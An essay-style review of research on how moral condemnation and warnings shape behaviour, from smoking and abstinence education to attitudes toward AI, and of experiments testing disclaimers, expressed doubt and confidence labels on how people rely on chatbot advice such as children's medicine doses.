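A warning can sound like a claim to superiority when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Charlotte learned nothing about Dan from criticism that took no sacrifice, and *Green and Generous* (2026), a review of research on virtue signalling about the environment, lists cost among the things that affect whether a signal looks genuine or self-serving. The audience and setting matter too. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports experiments in which paying people to punish others made those they punished contribute less. Alam and Rai argue that the payment obscured the punishers' motives. The experiments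 tested punishment, not warnings, but if the result carries over, people should be more suspicious of a warning from a company that sells AI detectors than of one from a programmer who gives up a convenient habit.

A warning may be heard as a claim to superiority when it blames a person's character. Minson and Monin found in an experiment that thinking about a moral judgement lowers people's opinion of the judge. They did not compare criticism of a person with criticism of an act, so the idea that "careless parent" would cause more resentment than "this is a dangerous way to work out a dose" is an inference.

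A warning may be heard as a claim to superiority when the speaker has a higher position than the listener. This is mostly inference from Sarkar's argument and from Tosi and Warmke's complaint that some grandstanders present themselves as superior judges of morality. Pavey found that authority makes prohibitions more irritating, but that finding concerns reactance, not perceived superiority. Expertise is also a legitimate kind of higher position, and a pharmacist knows more about doses than most parents. Tosi and Warmke accept that some people may have better moral insight than others, but say they should give reasons that everyone can follow. A pharmacist who explains that the dose depends on the child's weight gives a reason that a parent can check.

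A warning may sound superior when it offers no alternative. In experimental games, people prefer partners who help to partners who punish. Giving a parent the poison line's number is a form of help, and it takes up the time of the specialist who answers the phone. No one has tested whether printing the number below a rebuke would make the rebuke sound less superior.

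## What happens over the years when a behaviour is condemned

Someone who finds a rebuke smug may ignore it, and an experimenter who surveys them ten minutes later will record a failure. But the same rebuke may be one of thousands that make the habit embarrassing for that person's children. Most experiments on warnings measure opinions within minutes of reading, and few follow people for more than a month, so they can't detect a change that takes a generation. Researchers also can't randomly assign countries to thirty years of disapproval or thirty years of plain facts. The evidence on slow change comes from history, where condemnation usually arrives together with new laws, new discoveries or higher prices, so its own effect is hard to separate from theirs.

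### How a habit becomes a moral matter

The psychologist Paul Rozin brought the idea of moralisation into psychology in the 1990s, with smoking and vegetarianism as his main examples. In 1997 he and two colleagues compared people who had given up meat for their health with people who had given it up on moral grounds. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided more kinds of animal food.

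Rozin and his colleagues argued that values spread in ways that preferences don't. Parents pass values on to their children more reliably than tastes, and governments and other institutions will support a value. If so, a message experiment misses much of the effect of condemnation, because it doesn't measure changes in the reader's children or in the law. Contrary to one prediction, the moral vegetarians liked meat about as much as the other vegetarians did. People may therefore still be tempted by a habit they condemn, which gives them a reason to do it in secret.

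Rozin's work gave disgust a large part in the process. Sam Pratt, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the roles of disgust and harm in five online studies with over 2,000 US adults. He describes them in Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*. In one, people read about somebody who attended a public event while ill. The illness was contagious, unpleasant to look at, both or neither. Readers judged the person most harshly when the illness was contagious, and unpleasant symptoms alone were not enough to make attending seem immoral.

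Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to infect other people, so that study may only show people applying a rule they already had. Another study looked at a habit few people have moral views about, taking sleep aids such as melatonin. Some participants read that sleep aids cause road deaths by making drivers drowsy, and others read that they prevent road deaths by improving sleep. Both groups came to see taking sleep aids in more moral terms, the first condemning it and the second praising it.

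Pratt's results suggest that stating a fact about harm to somebody else can moralise a habit, even if the statement blames nobody. The warning "Chatbots have given parents wrong doses for their children" would probably make asking a chatbot look morally worse, whatever the writer intended. A health agency can avoid calling parents careless, but it can hardly warn them of this danger without mentioning children.

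### Smoking

Smoking is the best evidence that stigma can change behaviour. Film stars and doctors endorsed it through the 1950s, but by the 1990s Americans widely saw it as disgusting, inconsiderate and wrong. Many gave it up over much the same period. In US government surveys, about 42 per cent of adults smoked in 1965, 33 per cent in 1980, 25 per cent in 1990 and under 12 per cent in 2022.

The order of events weakens the case a little. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, but the first influential studies of lung cancer in smokers' wives came out only in 1981. The nine-point fall before 1980 therefore came before there was much evidence that smoking killed non-smokers. People who quit in those years had heard mainly about the danger to themselves, although campaigners had already begun to complain about other people's smoke.

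The later fall in smoking had many causes. Economists estimate that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4 per cent, and American governments raised tobacco taxes repeatedly. They also banned smoking in many workplaces, and nicotine patches made it easier to stop. Disapproval of smoking helped to pass the laws, so stigma deserves some of the credit for their effects.

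The "truth" advertisements, one of the best-measured anti-smoking campaigns, blamed the tobacco companies rather than smokers. They began running across the United States in 2000 and told teenagers how the industry had deceived people. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared places where the advertisements ran more and less often, and estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in smoking among school pupils between 1999 and 2002. The rate fell from 25.3 to 18.0 per cent, so the campaign's share was about 1.6 percentage points. This evidence supports Bender and Muldowney, who want the blame to fall on companies, better than it supports blaming AI users.

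Stigma also did harm. In American surveys, roughly one smoker in ten has admitted hiding the habit from a doctor or other health worker, who then can't offer help with quitting. Smoking is now several times as common among Americans who left school early as among those with postgraduate degrees, so contempt for smokers falls increasingly on people with less money.

### Sex education

The best evidence against moralised warnings comes from teaching teenagers to abstain from sex until marriage. From 1996 the US government funded programmes that had to present faithful marriage as "the expected standard of human sexual activity" and teach that sex outside it was likely to be harmful. The programmes combined a safety warning with a moral standard. They could not promote contraception.

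In 2007 the research firm Mathematica published an evaluation commissioned by Congress. Researchers had randomly assigned 2,057 young people either to one of four such programmes or to a control group, then surveyed them four to six years later. The programmes had neither delayed sex nor made it riskier. In both groups 49 per cent had never had sex, the rest had started at the same average age, 14.9, and condom use was about equal.

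Janet Rosenbaum (2009) matched teenagers who had taken a virginity pledge with similar teenagers who had not. Five years later, the two groups had about the same rates of premarital sex and sexually transmitted infection, but the pledgers were less likely to use contraception, and 82 per cent of them denied having pledged. Perhaps some pledgers didn't buy condoms because that would have meant planning to break a promise. Similarly, a parent who has sworn off asking chatbots about doses might see no reason to learn how to check the answers, and so be unable to check one if they later ask anyway.

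A course that gave similar advice without the moral standard did better. John Jemmott and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 662 Black American pupils, aged about 12 on average, to different courses. One encouraged pupils to put off sex until they were more prepared, and its designers avoided a moralistic tone and did not disparage condoms. Within two years, about a third of those pupils had had sex, compared with almost half of those who took a course on general health. The better result can't be attributed to tone alone, because this course also encouraged a shorter wait than the federal programmes did, and the researchers followed its pupils for less time.

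Another weakness of the marriage standard was that few people met it. On Bicchieri's account of norms, people conform partly because they believe that others do, and teenagers presumably suspected that most people had sex before marriage. A 2007 analysis by Lawrence Finer found that about 95 per cent of Americans had done so by the age of 44. Smokers, by contrast, were a minority of American adults even in 1965, so their critics could point out that most adults didn't smoke.

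Chatbot use is already more common than smoking was then, so a norm against using chatbots at all would require about half the population to change their habits. Far fewer adults use them for medical advice, so most people would already be following a norm against that use.

### Covid-19 precautions

Moral judgements changed much faster during the pandemic than they had with smoking, over three years rather than decades. Within weeks in 2020, people began to regard crowded parties as selfish, and soon afterwards they saw going without a mask in shops the same way. By the end of 2022 most Americans had stopped wearing masks. Many who had condemned others for not wearing one must have been among them, so moral judgements can evidently be temporary. But by then governments had dropped their rules and vaccines had made infection less dangerous, so people may have been reassessing the risk or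 simply following the law.

Rules changed behaviour where they carried consequences. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer (2022) found that requiring Covid certificates for entry to public places raised vaccination in countries where uptake had been below average, including France and Italy. These rules imposed a penalty without needing to insult anyone, so their success is little evidence that blame works.

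Concealment was common too. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,733 US adults, and 42 per cent admitted misleading others about their precautions or breaking rules such as quarantine. Some had told companions they were being more careful than they were. Common explanations were that people wanted life to feel normal or to exercise their personal freedom, which sounds at least as much like reactance as like shame. The survey had no comparison group living under rules that nobody moralised, so it can't show how much of the lying was caused by moral pressure.

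### How far AI has become a moral matter

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and four colleagues, is the main attempt to measure whether AI is following the same path. Its first study examined 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language at levels comparable to those about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food, even though the period includes the pandemic, when Americans argued fiercely about vaccines. Moral language in the AI headlines surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

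Headlines also reflect how journalists write. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to identify the moral of each of 12,924 news articles from 12 English-language outlets. About 8,900 covered AI, and the rest were a comparison group. Cautionary morals, such as those about risk, ethics or regulation, were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles on AI than in those from China, India and the Middle East.

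But North American news was more negative in general. An estimated 33 per cent of its AI articles were negative in tone, compared with 41 per cent of its articles on other subjects. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary lessons shrank to 5.0 points. That adjustment may remove too much, since an article about exploitation is negative partly because of its moral. The words most typical of the North American articles included "greed" and "exploitation", which are more likely to be accusations against companies than against someone asking a chatbot about a dose.

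The public is less moralistic about AI than headlines suggest. In representative surveys of Americans, the share who opposed a use of AI outright ranged from 6 to 44 per cent, depending on the use. Most of these opponents were consequence insensitive, meaning their opposition did not depend on the use's consequences. They also tended to show two other marks of moral conviction, quantity insensitivity (thinking a small violation as bad as a large one) and universalism (holding that the use is wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs). In August 2026 Inzlicht, introducing an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, stressed that such people are a minority, however loud.

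Absolute opponents of AI use are a smaller minority than absolute opponents of GM food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin, in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, found that 64 per cent of a US sample opposed GM food. Of those opponents, 71 per cent wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits, which is 45 per cent of the whole sample. Even the least popular use of AI had a smaller share of opponents than that 45 per cent, counting people who objected for any reason.

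*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), which covers the United States, France and Germany, reports that people who oppose such food on moral grounds are less willing to eat it and more willing to campaign against it. Yet over 90 per cent of the maize and soya that American farmers plant is genetically modified, and most Americans eat food made from these crops. A large group can condemn a product for years without making it rare, especially if the product is cheap and hard to notice. Software companies now build AI into products that people already use, so AI may be equally hard to avoid.

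The last study is the most important for understanding the public's behaviour. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited survey participants back 75 and 573 days later to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. In this task they found the 42 per cent drop in AI use for each standard deviation of moralisation. If somebody with an average moralisation score used AI for 10 pieces of grading, somebody one standard deviation above average, which usually means higher than about five people in six, would use it for about 6. If the same proportion applied again, somebody two standard deviations above average would use it for 3 or 4.

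Attitudes that predict behaviour months later are evidently more than a passing mood. But people who moralise AI may have less practice with it, and inexperience alone could make them reluctant to use it. Some may have objected specifically to machine grading.

### Judging uses one at a time

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) found that people's judgements depend on the qualities of each use, whereas Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found one general attitude to AI. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues listed 100 ways of using or treating AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The 589 American participants each considered 12 of them. For each one, they ticked which of five descriptions applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then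 rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

Eriksson and colleagues averaged the answers for each use, then predicted each use's acceptability from its five qualities, using a formula fitted to the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in acceptability, compared with 69.6 per cent when they used only risk and benefit. The table gives the formula's weights for personal uses and for uses by organisations. Each weight is the change in the predicted rating, on a seven-point scale, if everyone rather than no one ticked that quality.

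| Quality | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 2.72 | 1.05 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 | −0.99 |

The weights for benefit in organisations and for accountability in personal uses could be due to chance. As an example of one of the other weights, if better chatbots cut the share of people who think it risky to ask a chatbot about a dose from, say, 70 per cent to 20 per cent, the formula would predict a rating about half a point higher (0.5 × 1.04). Uses that people see as dishonest or unnatural would still be rated lower for that, even if they were perfectly safe.

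The 91.4 per cent figure probably overstates how well the qualities predict judgement. Averaging hides disagreements between individuals, and the same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, so somebody who disliked a use may have ticked "risky" to match. Eriksson and colleagues therefore measured each quality again by averaging the views of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The formula still accounted for 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is a safer estimate.

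The two studies can be reconciled because one compares people and the other compares uses. Some people may disapprove of AI in general more than others do, while almost everyone thinks that biased training data is worse than a machine-drafted email. A campaigner who wants to change how people see one use can appeal to its particular qualities, but people's general attitude to AI is probably harder to change.

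### Dogma or disbelief

Researchers infer consequence insensitivity from how people answer an unusual question. In research on GM food, people were asked whether they agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it". Someone may agree because they would think it wrong even then, on a fixed principle that may be a good one, such as respect for consent. Someone else may agree because they don't believe the benefits will be great or the risks minor, and evidence might change their mind.

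Baron and Leshner (2000) studied such absolute statements in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* They asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old forest or using baby rabbits to test cosmetics. In 57 per cent of cases, students called the action unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify it. The students could think of some for about half of their absolute answers, but withdrew only about a tenth of them.

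Most people therefore kept their absolute answers when mildly challenged, while some had answered hastily. A second experiment added an option for people who could imagine exceptions but thought that none occurred in the real world. Baron and Leshner point out that these people would look like absolutists in an ordinary survey, although a real exception should in principle persuade them. In later experiments, people were also less absolute when the harm was smaller or less likely, so some were weighing consequences.

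Researchers disagree about which emotions lie behind absolute answers. Scott and colleagues found that absolute opponents of GM food were more easily disgusted than other opponents. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, replied that people use "disgusted" to mean several things. In sessions weeks apart, they asked 130 students for more precise reactions to such things as a stranger's sweaty palms. Absolute opposition to new technology was predicted by a tendency to feel "creeped out", which the students associated with unease about a possible threat, but not by nausea or gagging.

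On that account, many absolutists object because they fear unknown dangers, so a survey question that has them assume the risks are minor removes the reason for their objection. Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, defended the earlier finding and called the new disgust measures questionable. Inbar also worked on the AI study, which measures opposition the same way.

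Opponents of AI may refuse to assume its benefits because they don't see them, and some results fit this explanation. In the study of 100 uses, people who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of .69) but hardly agreed about which were more beneficial (.20). People who moralise AI typically give practical reasons, which could also be sincere. If so, the survey asked them to set aside what worried them.

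An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded the risks and benefits of AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not those of its fourth example, chatbots. Many people have seen a chatbot be useful, so they may find the premise of the question easier to accept.

A better survey would separate the two groups. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI, notes that to measure opposition that depends on outcomes, a survey has to vary the outcomes, such as how well a weapon performs or how many civilians it harms. For doses, researchers could describe a trial in which a chatbot made fewer mistakes than parents reading the label, then ask people whether they believed the result and whether a parent might use that chatbot. People who believed the result and still said no would be consequence insensitive. Those who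 didn't believe it would need a trial they trusted.

### When condemnation is worth its cost

The example of smoking suggests conditions under which condemnation can change a norm. Most adults already did not smoke, other people could see and smell the smoke, and evidence emerged that it harmed bystanders. Smokers could get help to quit, and laws extended the change to places where disapproval alone would not have been enough. Abstinence teaching had almost none of these advantages, since most adults had broken its rule themselves and teenagers had sex in private.

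AI use is most like smoking when other people notice it and have to put up with it, as when a colleague recognises pasted chatbot text. Disapproval could plausibly become a norm there. This seems less likely when nobody is watching, as when a parent asks a chatbot about a dose at midnight. Experience may also weaken disapproval over time. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who had experience of a use of AI generally accepted it more, though they may equally have tried it because they already accepted it.

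Condemnation does the most harm when people who carry on also stop asking for help. Suppose it makes *s* users in 100 stop, and each of them avoids a harm *h*. Of those who carry on, a share *q* start hiding the habit, which does each of them an extra harm *k*. Condemnation does more good than harm only if *s* × *h* is greater than (100 − *s*) × *q* × *k*.

For smoking, *h* is much larger than *k*, because the habit kills up to half of those who keep it up, and hiding it from a doctor adds far less harm. Suppose a campaign gets 20 of 100 smokers to stop and a quarter of the rest to hide their smoking. If hiding is a tenth as harmful as smoking, the campaign prevents 20 units of harm and causes 2. When people ask chatbots about doses, most of the harm comes from wrong answers that nobody catches. Concealment makes those more likely, so *k* may be nearly as large as *h*. If the two are equal,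 the same campaign prevents 20 units of harm and causes 20. These figures are invented, but the difference between the cases does not depend on them. A campaign against a habit that is usually harmless has to stop far more people to justify driving others to hide it.

The other harm is to people who stop revising their view of a risk when the evidence changes. This harm was small for cigarettes, because the evidence against them kept getting stronger. Even with cigarettes, people may have been slow to accept a less harmful substitute. In 2023, 57 per cent of adult smokers in England thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking, according to a University College London survey, although health authorities there consider it much less harmful. News stories about vaping probably did more to cause that belief than moral attitudes did, but a smoker who holds it has less reason to switch.

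Chatbots change much faster than cigarettes, so a judgement that was sound when people made it may be out of date in two years, and people who hold it as a principle may never revisit it. The harm depends on what people learn to condemn. The rule "Decent parents don't ask chatbots" gets worse each time chatbots get better at doses. "Don't give a child a dose that nobody has checked" expresses the same duty and will not need revising, because a parent can follow it whether the check comes from a pharmacist, the packet or, one day, a chatbot that has proved reliable.

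## Which warnings help people judge when to rely on AI

People cannot check every answer a chatbot gives them, so a warning is more useful if it helps them choose which ones to check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites research in which 88 per cent of the statements in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. A parent, by contrast, can get every dose of medicine checked, because questions about doses are rare and a packet or a pharmacist is usually at hand.

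### Less trust is not better judgement

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Calibrated reliance means following advice in proportion to how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. For example, a chatbot may be reliable about what a medical term means but unreliable about the dose for a particular child, so one fixed level of trust would be too low for the first question or too high for the second.

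Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user working alone would get half of those 80 right, and half of the other 20. The user's score then depends on which of the AI's answers they follow.

| What the user follows | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 90 per cent of answers, at random | 72 | 18 | 77 |
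| 60 per cent of answers, at random | 48 | 12 | 68 |
| 95 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones | 76 | 6 | 85 |
| Only the right answers | 80 | 0 | 90 |

In the second row, the user takes 72 right answers from the AI and gets five of the other ten questions right alone, for a total of 77. If a blanket warning then cuts the share they follow to 60 per cent, they take 48 right answers from the AI and get 20 of the other 40 right alone, for a total of 68. The warning has reduced overreliance, since the user follows 12 wrong answers instead of 18. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers followed would call the warning a success, although the user now gets nine more questions wrong.

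The user in the fourth row rejects four of the AI's right answers and 14 of its wrong ones, and gets half of those 18 questions right alone. Those nine, plus the 76 right answers the user followed, bring the score to 85. The user followed 82 answers in total. Someone who followed 82 at random would score about 75, so the other ten points come from knowing which answers to follow.

A blanket warning can still help if people can turn to a more accurate source. For example, if a user takes every question on which they reject the AI's answer to a pharmacist who is right 99 per cent of the time, they score about 82 when they follow 90 per cent of the AI's answers and about 88 when they follow 60 per cent. The same loss of trust would lower their score if they had to guess instead.

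The scores also count every mistake equally, although a wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong quiz answer. If a wrong dose would do 100 times as much harm as the inconvenience of a phone call, a parent should phone if the chance of a mistake is above one in 100. "Always call" could therefore be sensible advice on children's doses even when a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, but advising people to distrust chatbots in general is much harder to justify.

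### General warnings that AI makes mistakes

The simplest warning is a sentence telling people that AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such sentences in three experiments. Participants played the part of doctors and classified invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, all with the same mixture of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

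The first experiment divided 175 students into three groups. One was told that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 per cent were correct, and the third was told nothing about its accuracy. On the samples that the AI got wrong, the uninformed group made mistakes 29 per cent of the time, the "80 per cent correct" group 20 per cent and the "20 per cent wrong" group 13 per cent. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between the two informed groups could easily be due to chance. Only the difference between the "20 per cent wrong" group and the uninformed group was clear.

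The second experiment replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made mistakes on about 17 per cent of the samples that the AI got wrong, while those who did not read it made mistakes on about 30 per cent. The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who read it made mistakes on 32 per cent of the samples that the AI got wrong, and people who did not made mistakes on 35 per cent. The group without AI made mistakes on only 4 per cent of the same samples.

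The warning may have helped more once the AI was turned off. Participants who had worked with the AI tended to repeat its mistake on their own, though less often if they had read the warning (15 per cent compared with 24). That difference was not clear-cut either. The same warning sentence had a substantial effect in one experiment and little in the next.

The warnings did no visible harm, since all the groups classified the other samples about equally well. But the task was easy, and people without AI got about 97 per cent of the samples right, compared with 83 per cent for the AI. Ignoring the AI completely would have been the best strategy, so a warning that reduced trust could hardly do damage. The result may not apply to a parent who asks a chatbot about a dose, usually because they don't know the answer.

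*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that give the public information on an organisation's behalf, and on similar tools. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. In one randomised trial, medical students saw diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with or without the usual notice that it can make mistakes, and the notice did not change how far they followed the advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular falsehoods that AI had written.

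Blanchard and colleagues explain this by separating three steps that researchers often treat as one: doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to act on it. Checking can also fail. A parent might doubt a chatbot's dose, look at the packet, misread it and give the wrong amount. Most studies measure only the last step, so when a warning has no effect, researchers can't tell whether people didn't doubt the answer, didn't check it or checked it badly.

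### A chatbot that expresses doubt

Early chatbot experiments put the warning inside the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most saw answers from an invented AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". Participants could also look things up.

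The first-person phrase lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent and raised accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. The impersonal phrase raised accuracy to 67.9 per cent, but that increase could be due to chance. Participants without AI were 74.2 per cent accurate, at least as good as any other group. Nearly all of them searched the web, compared with only about a fifth of those who saw the AI's answers without either phrase.

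Kim and colleagues attached the doubt at random to right and wrong answers, so it gave no clue about which were wrong. It helped because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra caution worthwhile. Within the first-person group, doubt raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects held, random doubt would stop helping once the AI was right about 74 per cent of the time, because there would be too few mistakes left to catch. With an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy would fall by about 0.7 points. The estimate is rough, since these differences are uncertain and a comparison between groups found no loss on the right answers. Still, it suggests that a warning that worked with the chatbots of 2023 could be useless or harmful with more accurate ones.

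### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a hidden answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three kinds of caution in a study of 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad.

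One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the user's full situation. A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

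| Logic questions | Followed right advice (per cent) | Resisted wrong advice (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66 | 44 |
| Reminder to verify | 71 | 56 |
| Highlighted words | 52 | 62 |
| Hidden answer | 58 | 63 |

Highlighting and hiding the answer both helped people resist wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, but that drop could be due to chance. Only the reminder appeared to help people both follow right advice and resist wrong advice. Bo and colleagues measured how well people told right advice from wrong by dividing the rate at which they followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they could not tell the two apart. The ratio was 1.17 for plain advice (66 divided by 56) and 1.62 with the reminder (71 divided by 44).

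That is the best result for a disclaimer in this research, but it is fragile. The reminder did not produce the same improvement with the jars. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind without adjusting for their number, and about two would look significant by chance even if none of the methods worked. They conclude that the three methods often reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

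People were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly. In a similar classroom experiment, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, 2024) gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for a hard question about databases. On average, the students lost a tenth of the mark after consulting it, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Reminders inside the tutor's replies may have limited the damage. A warning that relies on people noticing their own uncertainty will not help those who have just become surer of a wrong answer.

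Extra work can also put people off good advice. In the jar task, hiding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt, and reduced the share who moved at all towards good advice from 91 to 67 per cent. People who find a check tiresome may skip the advice rather than look for mistakes in it.

### Confidence that varies from one answer to the next

A label showing how likely each answer is to be right gives people a basis for deciding which answers to trust. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles. They solved each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right for ten puzzles. The label was accurate for eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a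 wrong one), misleading for seven and "medium" for five.

Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with accurate labels and by only 2 on those with misleading ones. With misleading labels, people tended to accept wrong suggestions given with high confidence and often rejected right suggestions given with low confidence. An index of how much people rejected right suggestions, where 1 marks an even balance between rejecting and accepting them, was 0.54 with accurate labels and 6.29 with misleading ones.

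The experiment had no group that saw the suggestions without labels, and it used different puzzles for the accurate and misleading labels. It therefore shows that labels influence people strongly, but not that a real system's labels would work better than no labels. The "accurate" labels were also never wrong, whereas a real chatbot's stated confidence would sometimes mislead. Unjustified doubt harmed people's judgement as much as unjustified confidence did, which is a good reason not to attach "I may be wrong" to every answer.

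Only the system that gives an answer can label it, so a poster or public health campaign has to give more general warnings, such as describing the kinds of question on which chatbots tend to fail. In a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tended to go wrong helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Later work in the same review found that links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Unlike a source, an explanation may make an answer sound complete without making it easier to check.

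The same review notes that none of the studies compared how closely people checked a risky kind of content, such as medical advice, with how closely they checked a safe kind. This gap affects any warning about doses, because nobody knows whether naming a risky category makes people check only that category more carefully or distrust everything.

Warnings about accuracy also leave out mistakes that begin with the user. Blanchard and colleagues summarise a trial with 1,298 members of the public in which language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The problem lay in the exchange between person and model. For example, a parent who forgets to give a child's weight can get a bad answer from an accurate chatbot,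 and the warning "AI can make mistakes" does not remind them to mention it.

### Notices that people stop seeing

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but people who use a chatbot daily see the same notice hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues suspected that people would learn to ignore it, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, but their experiment was too short to test this.

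Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs that a disclaimer can raise trust in AI. Fifty-two people rated short passages of advice about money, health and AI, with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. Some said that a disclaimer on the AI passages made the system seem honest and aware of its limits, so they trusted it more. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

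This is weak evidence. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as everyone else, so the question can't have measured much. Nobody saw the notices over weeks or months. A disclaimer could plausibly work as a sign of honesty, since people trust a friend who admits to being unsure, but the only support for this in the study is a few remarks, with no measured effect.

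Stronger evidence shows that notices reach some users and not others. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer that was right half the time. Participants could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded what they opened. Some checked every answer and some checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on how they already felt about chatbots and hardly at all on the answer. A reminder to check would be unnecessary for the first group, and the second could easily ignore it.

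In that experiment, people who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, while those who used an ordinary web search were not. Asking a second system may not have caused the accuracy, since people who do so may know more about chatbots. Still, telling people to "look it up" is evidently not always good advice. People also agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its style was warm and friendly than when it was neutral, so a friendly manner may weaken a warning shown below the reply.

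### The medical disclaimers that disappeared

Chatbot companies had meanwhile removed most of their medical notices. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reported the fall described earlier, to under 1 per cent of answers by 2025. According to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, the researchers counted only statements that the system was not qualified to give medical advice, and excluded suggestions to see a doctor.

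That definition explains why another study seems to contradict the finding. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four leading models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent advised consulting a medical professional. The advice became more insistent as cases became more urgent, so it did give some information about urgency. But three of the four models usually gave an explicit referral even when a doctor and a psychologist had judged the case mild enough for online advice to be sufficient at first. A user told to see a doctor for both a sore throat and chest pain therefore has to judge the urgency from the tone of the advice.

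Researchers disagree more about how much the decline in medical disclaimers matters than about the decline itself. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* quotes Daneshjou's team as fearing that people will overestimate chatbots that carry no disclaimer. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT suspects that companies want to seem more trustworthy as they compete for users. Pataranutaporn adds that a company that leaves users to judge its chatbot's advice frees itself from the duty to give correct advice.

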